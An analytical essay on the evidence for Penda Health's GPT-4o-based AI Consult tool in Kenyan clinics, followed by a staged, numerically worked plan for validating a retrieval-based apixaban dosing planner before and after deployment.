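Korom and colleagues compared about 40,000 visits in early 2025. Penda had randomly given AI Consult to half the clinical officers in each of 15 clinics, and 57 officers with the tool and 49 without it took part. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. These are the results for the last seven weeks, after a month in which officers got used to it:

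| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. The standard was strict enough to count an unnecessarily broad antibiotic as an error.

Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained a treatment error only somewhat more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.22). Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference rather than create a false one, so this is not a strong reason to doubt the improvement. A bigger problem is that the physicians saw only the notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. By the end of the study, officers with AI Consult typically wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared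 with 490 for the others.

When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered. OpenAI funded the study, and all but one of the authors worked for OpenAI or Penda.

During the month of adjustment, officers with AI Consult at first left serious alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as officers who could not see the alerts. Treatment errors fell by only 4%, which may have been chance. Penda then coached the officers and showed each one how they ranked against colleagues. Their share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%. Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable by then, so coaching may not explain the whole improvement.

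### The trial's main result

The randomised trial began in April 2025, four days after the earlier study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, under the title *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

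The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians who didn't know which group each patient was in decided which events counted as treatment failure.

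Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours AI Consult, whereas the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it.

### How the adjusted result can reverse the raw rates

The raw counts give odds of failure of 102/4,591 with AI Consult and 94/4,560 without it, for an odds ratio of 1.08. But the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group and 9% of the others. At Pipeline, 90 patients saw an officer with the tool and 585 saw one without it.

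If treatment fails more often at the clinics where more patients had AI Consult, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. Two invented clinics show how this works:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 2 of 200 (1.0%) | 9 of 600 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 32 of 1,200 (2.7%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |

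The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients were at Clinic A, where failure is more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjustment compares patients within the same clinic, and in the Kenyan trial it also accounts for some officers having more failures than others.

The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, which fits this explanation. This agreement between clinics is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

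The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it does not show that the tool works. The interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to 1 more. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which the result makes unlikely. A smaller benefit is still quite possible, so their statement that AI Consult "did not reduce treatment failure" is a little too strong.

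Most of these patients would probably have recovered anyway. About 60% had a fever or an infection, and many common conditions clear up by themselves, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. If so, even much better decisions would prevent few failures.

Under this outcome, some good care may also count as failure. A return visit with unresolved symptoms counts as a treatment failure, and patients who expect an antibiotic and don't get one may be more likely to come back. In the earlier study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate drugs later sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones.

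### Better notes and cheaper antibiotics

The expert panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with AI Consult had higher odds of a better rating for diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), completeness of the note (1.68) and treatment plan (1.71). All three differences were very unlikely to be due to chance.

These are process outcomes, and even as measures of process they need careful interpretation. Officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so the panel was partly rating text written by GPT-4o. A record could include a plan to explain warning signs to a mother, for example, even if no one explained them to her.

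The researchers found little difference between the groups in the specific decisions they checked. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI Consult group received correct antibiotic treatment, including no antibiotic where none was needed, compared with 46% in the other group. New diagnoses of high blood pressure and of malnutrition in children were about equally common in both groups. Some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

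Spending on antibiotics was lower with AI Consult, by an adjusted average of $0.15 per patient (95% confidence interval $0.04 to $0.25). GPT-4o cost about $0.04 per patient, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the software. Officers prescribed antibiotics to about the same share of feverish patients with and without AI Consult, so they may have chosen cheaper ones. The researchers made this comparison after the trial, along with comparisons for other types of drugs, which makes a chance finding more likely.

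### What the panel thought of 1,000 serious alerts

To find out whether the advice was safe, the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

The panel therefore considered 42 pieces of advice (4.2%) unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and 918 sound. The advice did much better than the medication alerts Park and colleagues reviewed, few of which were clinically relevant.

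Korom and colleagues provide some evidence on the errors that AI Consult missed, which a review of red alerts can't find. They compared the final colour for each visit with the physicians' ratings. Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the treatment was still red at the end, and in 34% of those where it was green. The colour therefore helped identify treatment errors, but an officer who took green as proof of a good plan would often have been wrong. For tests, the colour didn't help identify errors, which physicians found in 29% of the red visits and 31% of the green ones.

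### Sound advice that officers did not use

Officers fully followed the advice in 195 of the 1,000 alerts, partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232. The panel considered the officer's response justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716.

At most 42 of those 716 unjustified responses can be cases of officers following unsafe advice, because only 42 recommendations were unsafe. That leaves at least 674. Presumably the panel did not object when officers fully followed sound advice, so in nearly all of the 674, officers must have ignored the advice or followed only part of it. They ignored advice only 232 times, so when they followed only part of it, they must often have left out something the panel thought important.

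This is the opposite of the over-reliance that researchers found with Prof. Valmed, and it may help explain why patients did not clearly benefit. Suppose that following all the sound advice would prevent one treatment failure in four. If officers followed a fifth of it and ignored the rest, they would prevent only one failure in 20, and the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.9%. Partly following other advice would prevent some more failures, but a trial of this size could not detect such a small change.

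Officers had several reasons to disregard alerts. Before the coaching in the earlier study, some wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the drugs, when it was too late to change the prescription. Others complained that the recommendations kept changing during a visit, or that alerts didn't reflect what they had written. One kept getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down.

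Some of the 716 responses may have been more sensible than they looked, because the panel worked from the record, whereas the officer had met the patient and may have known that a drug was out of stock or that the patient could not afford a test. But officers fully followed only 195 of the 918 sound recommendations, and it is hard to believe that they usually had a good reason not to.

Coaching might have helped, as it seems to have done in the earlier study. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives for officers to use AI Consult because they wanted to measure its effect in routine care. The result is therefore a better guide for a clinic that just switches on such a tool than for one that puts effort into getting staff to use it. Officers also seem to have spent little time on the advice, since the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups of the trial. In the earlier study, officers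 with AI Consult took about 16 minutes and the others 13.

### Harmful advice also reached the notes

Officers who ignore good advice may still accept harmful advice. A separate paper, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when officers still had to ask for advice. Physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. Yet in 62% of all visits, officers did not change their notes after seeing the advice.

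Comparing the advice with guidelines would have missed most of the harmful recommendations. The reviewers found that the advice on managing the patient departed from local guidelines in only 14 visits, so it agreed with them in at least 101 of the 115 visits with a harmful recommendation. They also found hallucinations in 50 visits, mostly misread abbreviations or drug names.

Penda's staff had earlier audited the same version and found no harmful advice in 99 visits. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%, well below the 7.8% that the outside physicians found. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The visits may have differed, or Penda's staff may have been more lenient. A hospital can guard against leniency by having outsiders do the review.

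### Rare harm and the decision not to extend the trial

During the trial, 27 patients went into hospital and 6 died, but the reviewers did not attribute any of these events to AI Consult. In an unplanned exploratory analysis, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went into hospital (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.94). Given this interval, AI Consult could have cut the odds of these events by 70% or nearly doubled them.

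Reviewers found no serious harm from the tool among 4,693 patients, which puts an upper bound of about 0.06% on the rate of such harm, or one patient in 1,560. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the result is compatible with up to about 250 cases of serious harm a year. The number could be higher if the reviewers missed harm caused by the tool, which is difficult to recognise when a sick patient gets worse after a plausible but wrong recommendation.

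The tool's safety was also measured while officers mostly did not follow its advice in full. If coaching persuaded them to follow nearly all of it, they would use more of the 918 sound recommendations but probably also more of the 42 unsafe ones. A clinic that improves uptake therefore has to keep checking for harm.

Agweyu and colleagues considered extending the trial to measure deaths and hospital admissions. Simulations showed that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference, and they decided against it because of the cost and logistics. At the original trial's pace, enrolling that many patients would have taken almost two and a half years.

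### After the model has been replaced

By the end of such a trial, the model would have been badly out of date. GPT-4o was already old when the results appeared, and Penda designed AI Consult so that it could swap in another model. The earlier study used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). Agweyu and colleagues report using the May 2025 version, but they enrolled their first patients in April, so either the model changed during the trial or the date is wrong. They describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

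A better model would probably give less unsafe advice and miss fewer errors. But the panel already considered 92% of the serious alerts sound, so better advice alone could not fix most of the 716 unjustified responses. OpenAI argues that the model no longer limits these tools. The company has an interest in saying so, but the trial supports the claim, at least for red alerts. The findings about when officers read alerts and whether they act on them are therefore likely to apply to models newer than GPT-4o.

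The safety figures are less likely to carry over. A new model might raise alerts in different cases, make different mistakes, or explain its advice so persuasively that officers follow it more often, including when it is wrong. AI Consult has a silent mode that records alerts without showing them, so Penda can check the first two before officers see the new model's advice. It could run both models on the same visits and have physicians review the cases where the colours or recommendations differ. To learn whether officers respond differently, it would have to show them the new alerts.

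## A validation plan for a retrieval-based treatment planner, worked with numbers

The Kenyan trial was unusual because it followed real patients. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of medical retrieval systems. Only two were prospective clinical studies, and in 140 (89%), researchers tested the system only offline, on stored questions or cases. Researchers tested the search separately from the final answer in 47 studies and checked whether citations were correct in 12.

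A hospital that wanted to use the apixaban planner could test it in seven stages, starting with the cheapest. The limits in this table are illustrations, and a hospital should choose its own before it sees any results.

| Stage | Main measure | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the use and version | Whether the team can reproduce the set-up | It cannot |
| 2. Test each step | Missed facts, wrong or outdated guidelines, citations that do not support the dose | Any step may fail in more than 1% of cases |
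| 3. Grade the plans | Potential for severe harm, dangerous doses | Plans are worse than doctors' own, or any of 3,000 doses is dangerous |
| 4. Plant errors | How often doctors accept a wrong plan | Accepted serious errors may exceed 1 per 1,000 plans |
| 5. Run silently, then with a few doctors | The same faults on local records, and use | Faults exceed the earlier limits, or doctors ignore the planner |
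| 6. Hold a randomised trial | Correct doses, strokes and bleeds | A safety board finds harm |
| 7. Monitor and retest | Changes in any of these measures | A limit is missed, in which case the old version returns |

### Fix the intended use and the version

A treatment planner is easier to test when its intended use is narrow. This one could be for clinic doctors who have already decided to give apixaban to an adult with atrial fibrillation. It would recommend only the dose, which the drug's label determines, and would not cover emergencies or the choice of drug.

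*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items that researchers should report, including the intended user, the degree of human oversight, the model's version and, where relevant, how to handle poor or missing data. For this planner, the last item means stating what it does when a patient's weight is missing. If a company runs the model on its own servers, researchers should also give the date of the test, because the company may update the model without changing its name.

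The version includes the prompt, the way the guidelines are split and the documents in the collection, as well as the language model, because changing any of these can change the advice. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends locking the model version, running each case more than once and starting each case in a fresh session so that earlier patients cannot influence later answers.

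Locking is easiest when the hospital runs the model on its own computers. Chanda and colleagues chose Llama 4 Scout for their study of physicians partly for this reason, but CORA was less accurate with it than with GPT-5, answering 62.2% of questions from recent case reports correctly instead of 80.5%.

### Test each step separately

The planner has to find the patient's facts, choose the right guideline, use its current version and cite a passage that establishes the dose. If each of these four steps succeeds 99.5% of the time and failures are independent, about 2% of plans contain at least one failure (1 − 0.995⁴). At 99% per step, nearly 4% do.

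A score for the final dose would not show which step had failed. It could also hide failures, because most patients need 5 mg, and the planner could give them the right dose without finding their weight. Zhao and colleagues add that if developers don't test the search separately, they may credit it with an improvement that came from a new prompt.

To test the search of patient records, a pharmacist could review 300 records by hand and note each patient's age, weight, creatinine and interacting drugs. The sample should include many patients near the cut-offs, such as 79- to 81-year-olds who weigh about 60 kg, and some with no recorded weight. The pharmacist then counts the records in which the planner lacked one of these facts and did not report the gap. If there are none, the rule of three would put the rate of unreported gaps below about 1% for patients like these.

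To check that the planner picks the right guideline, testers can ask about atrial fibrillation and about clots in the legs in almost the same words, including the terse wording of a busy doctor. They should also ask questions the collection cannot answer, to check that the planner declines.

To test whether the planner uses the current version of a document, the tester must leave a superseded version in the collection and ask about cases where the two differ. For the 2025 apixaban label, these would be cases about drug interactions rather than the adult dose. Of the 157 studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, only 9 tested how a system handles conflicting evidence.

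To check citation support, two pharmacists can compare each claim with its cited passage and decide whether the passage establishes the claim, contradicts it or only covers the same subject. They should report how often they agreed, which researchers did in only 26 of the 94 studies with human raters. The 1% limit is realistic only for the citation behind the dose, because gpt-5.4's quotes from guidelines fully supported only about three-quarters of its claims.

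A language model could do a first round of this checking, but it would need testing too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends tracking the checker's version and revalidating it periodically. Otherwise the planner's score may rise or fall only because the checker has changed.

### Grade whole plans, and check 3,000 doses

Next, experts should grade complete plans by the harm that each wrong or missing action could cause, as in NOHARM. The cases should come from the hospital's own records, cut off just before the doctor decided. As in the MYCIN study, some of the plans should be by doctors, and the experts should not know who wrote each plan. Without the doctors' plans for comparison, nobody can tell whether a 3% rate of potentially severe errors is good or bad.

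The cases should also cover more than the first prescription. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) graded models on the records of 405 patients, using 17,688 criteria written for each case. Most models made good decisions at the initial diagnosis. They made more outright errors when working out how far the cancer had spread, and often left out necessary actions at follow-up. They also did worse on broad questions.

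For apixaban, a follow-up case could be an 82-year-old man who weighs 75 kg and takes 5 mg twice daily. His creatinine has risen from 1.2 to 1.6 mg/dL since his last visit, so he now meets two of the label's criteria for a lower dose and needs 2.5 mg twice daily. The doctor asks only for a review of his medicines, and the planner has to detect the rise in creatinine.

Doses need a much larger test because dangerous ones should be rare. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one dose in 1,000 is dangerous takes about 3,000 plans without a dangerous dose (3 / 0.001). Checking that many is practical because the drug label gives the answer. A pharmacist records the facts, and a few lines of code apply the dosing rule. Grading 3,000 whole plans would take 1,500 hours if three experts each spent ten minutes on every plan, so a hospital would probably grade about 200 and accept a less precise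 result. If four of the 200 could cause severe harm, the true rate might be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%.

These 3,000 patients should be a random sample of those the planner is meant for. Borderline patients are better for finding faults, but they cannot show how often faults will occur in practice. The patients must also be different people, because a planner that gets a patient wrong once will often do so again. Suppose 300 patients were run ten times each to give 3,000 plans. With a correlation of 0.5 between plans for the same patient, the low end of the range in NOHARM, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. The 3,000 plans would then give as much information as about 545 independent ones, and the upper bound would be 0.55% instead of 0.1%.

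The rule can also reject a good planner. A planner that gives a dangerous dose in 0.05% of plans, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 plans without giving one. The hospital could instead allow one dangerous dose in about 4,750 plans, or two in about 6,300, which give the same upper bound. It has to choose before the test starts, because extending the test after each failure gives a bad planner extra chances to pass.

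### Plant errors and measure what doctors accept

An error in a plan can harm the patient only if the doctor acts on it:

harm from accepted errors = rate of serious errors × chance the clinician accepts them

In the CORA study, physicians gave up a right answer 65% of the time when a citation seemed to support the wrong advice, and 8% of the time when none did. Suppose 2% of plans contain a serious error, slightly below the lowest rate in NOHARM. Physicians would then accept 13 serious errors per 1,000 plans at the 65% rate and 1.6 at the 8% rate.

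These figures are illustrative and based on small samples, and the citations may not have caused the difference. Given the confidence intervals in the CORA study, the figure could be anywhere from 9 to 17 per 1,000 in the first case and from 0 to 4 in the second.

Still, the formula shows that a planner can become more dangerous as it becomes more accurate, if clinicians also accept its plans more often. A planner with a 1% error rate and 65% acceptance leads to 6.5 accepted errors per 1,000 plans, about four times as many as one with a 2% error rate and 8% acceptance.

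One estimate comes from real use. Agweyu and colleagues reviewed the 2024 version of AI Consult and found harmful advice in 7.8% of visits. Officers fully or partly adopted it in 58% of those, or about 45 per 1,000 visits overall. Most of the harmful advice raised only minor safety concerns. Advice raising major concerns appeared in 2.5% of visits, so if officers adopted this advice equally often, they did so in about 15 per 1,000 visits. Follow-up reviews found no patients who came to harm, so the formula counts opportunities for harm rather than injuries.

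A hospital can estimate how often its own doctors would accept the planner's advice by giving them written cases with planted errors. The cases would follow the design that Chanda and colleagues propose, varying the correctness of the plan and the quality of its citation independently. Each wrong plan would cite a passage that is on the right subject but doesn't support it, cite a passage that contradicts it, or cite nothing. The cases also need to include correct plans, because otherwise a display that made doctors reject everything would look safe.

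Another group of doctors should work on the same cases with the drug label but no planner. If 30% of doctors choose a planted wrong dose with the planner and 5% choose it without, the planner accounts for the difference of 25 percentage points. This comparison doesn't require doctors to commit to an answer before they see the advice, which few would do in a clinic.

Some of the planted errors should be omissions, such as a kidney test left out of the plan. The CORA rates may be a poor guide to these, because an omission gives a doctor no wrong statement to notice and no citation to check.

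The experiment needs about 135 decisions on each kind of wrong plan to have an 80% chance of telling a 35% acceptance rate from a 20% one. If sixty doctors each saw three plans of each kind, they would make 180 decisions per kind, which leaves some allowance for similarity between decisions by the same doctor. With three kinds of wrong plan, each doctor would see nine planted errors. The hospital should spread these over several sessions, among many more correct plans, because doctors who keep finding errors will be more careful than usual.

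The accuracy the planner needs depends on how often doctors accept its serious errors. To keep accepted errors below 1 per 1,000 plans, its rate of serious errors must be under 0.15% if doctors accept 65% of them, but can be up to nearly 1.25% if they accept 8%. Making errors easier to spot may take less work than removing them.

### Run silently at every site, then with a few doctors

During the silent trial, while doctors cannot see the plans, pharmacists review every case where the planner's dose differs from the doctor's. They also review a random sample of cases where the doses match, since both could be wrong.

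Each site needs its own trial because each stores its records differently. If the pharmacists at one hospital can find a weight for 73% of patients and the planner finds one for only 50%, the planner is probably missing a field or a type of note. The hospital should not start using the planner until someone has fixed this.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes a similar comparison, in which users check each assumption behind a benchmark against local conditions. Under its proposal, deployment is considered safe if performance drops little enough between the benchmark and local use. But a small drop shows only that the planner does about as well locally as on the benchmark. It could still be unsafe if its benchmark score was poor or did not measure what doctors do with the advice.

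After the silent trial, a few doctors can start using the planner, with a pharmacist checking each plan before the patient gets the drug. The hospital needs a usage log to see whether anyone opens the planner, as with the asthma and angina guidelines. Zhao and colleagues list disruption to work, excessive trust and slow responses among the common failures at this stage.

The DECIDE-AI reporting standard covers this first live use, including safety and how people interact with the system, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*. TRIPOD-LLM suits the earlier laboratory tests. For a randomised trial, SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol and CONSORT-AI the published results. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 11 items to the usual standard for trials, according to *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled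 Trials*. The added items include the skills users need and an analysis of the system's errors. None of these standards sets a pass mark for the system, so a study of a dangerous planner could still meet them in full.

### How many patients a trial needs

Ideally, a trial would show whether fewer patients die or go into hospital. The Kenyan trial recorded 33 deaths and hospital admissions among 9,347 patients, or about 0.35 per 100. Suppose 0.35% of patients would normally have such an event, and a planner could cut this by a fifth, to 0.28%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

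n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.0035 and p₂ = 0.0028, this gives about 100,500 patients per group.

The trial would have to randomise doctors rather than patients, so researchers have to multiply this number by the same design effect as in the asthma and angina trial, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinical officer, which implies an ICC of 0.0056. At that value, each group needs about 151,000 patients. At the Kenyan pace of enrolment, the trial would take more than seven years.

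Following the same clinicians for longer would not solve the problem. The design effect grows with the number of patients per clinician, so a group can never provide more information than (number of clinicians / ICC) independent patients would. For the 52 officers who had AI Consult, this ceiling is about 9,300. Reaching 100,500 would take at least 565 clinicians per group, however many patients each one treated. The true ICC for deaths and admissions may be lower than the trial assumed, which would reduce the number of clinicians needed, but a plan should not rely on this without data.

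A trial of the apixaban planner could more realistically measure whether patients get the right dose. In AUGUSTUS, 6.4% did not. Detecting a fall to 3.2% takes about 700 patients per group before accounting for clustering. With 20 patients per doctor and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so each group needs about 1,360 patients and 68 doctors. Correct dosing is a process outcome, but a reasonable one where the correct dose is already an accepted standard. The researchers should still count strokes and serious bleeds, though the trial would be too small to rule out a modest increase in either.

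The choice of control group matters as much as the sample size. In the Leeds program, the structured form alone produced more than half the improvement. The apixaban rule needs three numbers, so a simple calculator in the patient record might work as well as a language model. One group of doctors should therefore have the calculator. If the planner does no better, the hospital should install the calculator, which is cheaper and far easier to test. The planner is worth installing only if it does something the calculator cannot, such as finding a patient's weight in a nurse's note.

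In Kenya, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. Staff had to report deaths and other serious events to the board within 48 hours. The researchers also had to monitor who was using the tool, because a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the control group access to it. A trial of the planner needs the same arrangements, plus a written rule for when to pause, such as after any serious bleed that reviewers attribute to the planner's advice.

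### Monitor, and retest after every change

The share of plans with no weight is a more useful early warning than the number of serious errors, because serious errors are too rare and a hospital can count these plans automatically every day. If the share is normally 27% and jumps to 40%, someone should check whether a field in the patient record has changed. Nobody checked for this when the code for amiodarone changed.

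The MHRA warns against confusing statistical significance with clinical importance. Over 100,000 plans a month, a rise from 27.0% to 27.6% would be statistically significant but hardly worth acting on. Conversely, a stable average can hide a serious decline in a small group of patients.

Some changes are deliberate. In the second phase of the AI Airlock, NHS England worked out a change plan for a tool that writes hospital discharge summaries. The plan lists in advance which changes the team may make, including new prompts and a new underlying model, and what tests each must pass. A change is blocked if the new version misses a threshold. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) gives replacing Claude 3.7 with Claude 4.6 as an example of a change that such a plan might cover. The team used only synthetic data, so the exercise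 tested the procedure and not the safety of real updates. Draft UK regulations would allow such plans, but not for the lowest class of device.

The MHRA also found that the type of technical change is a poor guide to its importance. A hospital that stopped asking doctors to confirm each plan would remove a major safeguard without changing the model. Retesting should therefore depend on what the change could affect. For a new guideline, the hospital can run the cases where the old and new advice differ and check that the search no longer returns the old text. If the record system changes, the hospital should retest how well the planner finds patient facts. If the language model changes, it should repeat all the laboratory tests and the silent trial, and run at least a small experiment with planted errors, because the new model may explain wrong advice more persuasively.

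To compare the old and new models, the hospital can run both on the same 3,000 patients and review only the plans where the drug, dose or next step differs. If 5% of the plans differ, experts have only 150 to read. They would not find errors that both versions make, but those are already in the original test's error count.

It also helps to change one thing at a time. *Evolution of guideline-based male infertility responses by large language models* reports how three chatbots answered the same questions in 2025 and again in 2026, scored against largely the same guideline. Any large change in the scores should therefore come from the chatbots, not the guideline.

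### Where the medical precedent fits badly

Medicine's testing methods work best for products that do one thing and don't change. A sepsis score is a single number, and a drug is the same molecule at the end of a trial as at the start.

A treatment planner can answer almost any question, but 3,000 correct apixaban doses are no evidence that its insulin doses are correct. Repeating the test for 50 drugs would take 150,000 plans. Restricting the planner to topics the hospital has tested would be safer, but doctors may find it too limited and go back to a general chatbot that nobody at the hospital has tested. A compromise is to test the most common and most dangerous topics thoroughly, sample the rest, and show doctors whether the topic they are asking about was tested thoroughly or only sampled.

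Models also change faster than trials finish, as happened with GPT-4o in Kenya. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes Rosenthal and colleagues' proposal for dynamic deployment, in which developers update the model during a trial, under the trial's supervision. Such a trial tests the planner together with the rules for updating it, which is closer to what a hospital buys.

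The drawback is that the trial's result is an average across versions. If the first version prevents 40% of dosing errors and the second prevents none, a trial split equally between them will show about 20%, which is wrong for both. Researchers can report each version separately, but then each result comes from only half the patients. Dynamic deployment works best when the new version has already passed the laboratory and silent tests, which makes a large drop in performance unlikely.

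### The cost of waiting

These stages could take a year or more, and the delay may harm patients. Suppose a group of clinics starts 1,000 patients a month on apixaban and gets 6.4% of the doses wrong. If the planner prevented half of these errors, it would prevent 32 a month. If 2% of the planner's own doses were wrong, and doctors accepted those at the overall rate in the CORA study (17 of 48, or 35%), it would add about 7. Each month of delay would then mean about 25 more wrong doses. But if the doctors got only 1% of doses wrong, the planner would prevent 5 errors a month and add about 7, so each month of delay would mean about 2 fewer wrong doses.

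The limit of one accepted error per 1,000 plans would block the planner in both places, although in the first it would do more good than harm. There is a good case for a looser limit where doctors make many mistakes. The silent trial measures the error rates of both the doctors and the planner, so a hospital can make this calculation before the expensive stages begin. The hospital should also consider what improvements it could make straight away. If a calculator would prevent most of the 32 errors, waiting for the planner would do much less harm.

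In the review of AI Consult's early version, the tool reduced a risk already present in the officer's notes in 118 of 1,469 visits, and its harmful advice reached the final notes in 67. If every risk counts equally, withholding the tool would have done more harm than good, but a few severe errors could outweigh many small corrections.

A staged release can provide some of the benefit early. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* suggests limited releases with close monitoring and stopping criteria set in advance. The planner could go to a few doctors for 300 plans, then to more for 3,000, then to everyone. If 1% of plans led to an accepted serious error, the first 300 would produce about three such errors on average and have a 95% chance of revealing at least one. An immediate release covering 30,000 plans would produce about 300. An error that occurs once in 10,000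 plans would probably appear only after full release, so monitoring has to continue.

If the hospital chooses at random which doctors get the planner first, it can use those still waiting as a control group and run the release as a trial. This takes little extra time, but it works only if the hospital is willing to stop the release if the results are poor. Zhao and colleagues list monitoring without corrective action among the common failures after launch, so the hospital should name someone with the authority to switch the planner off.
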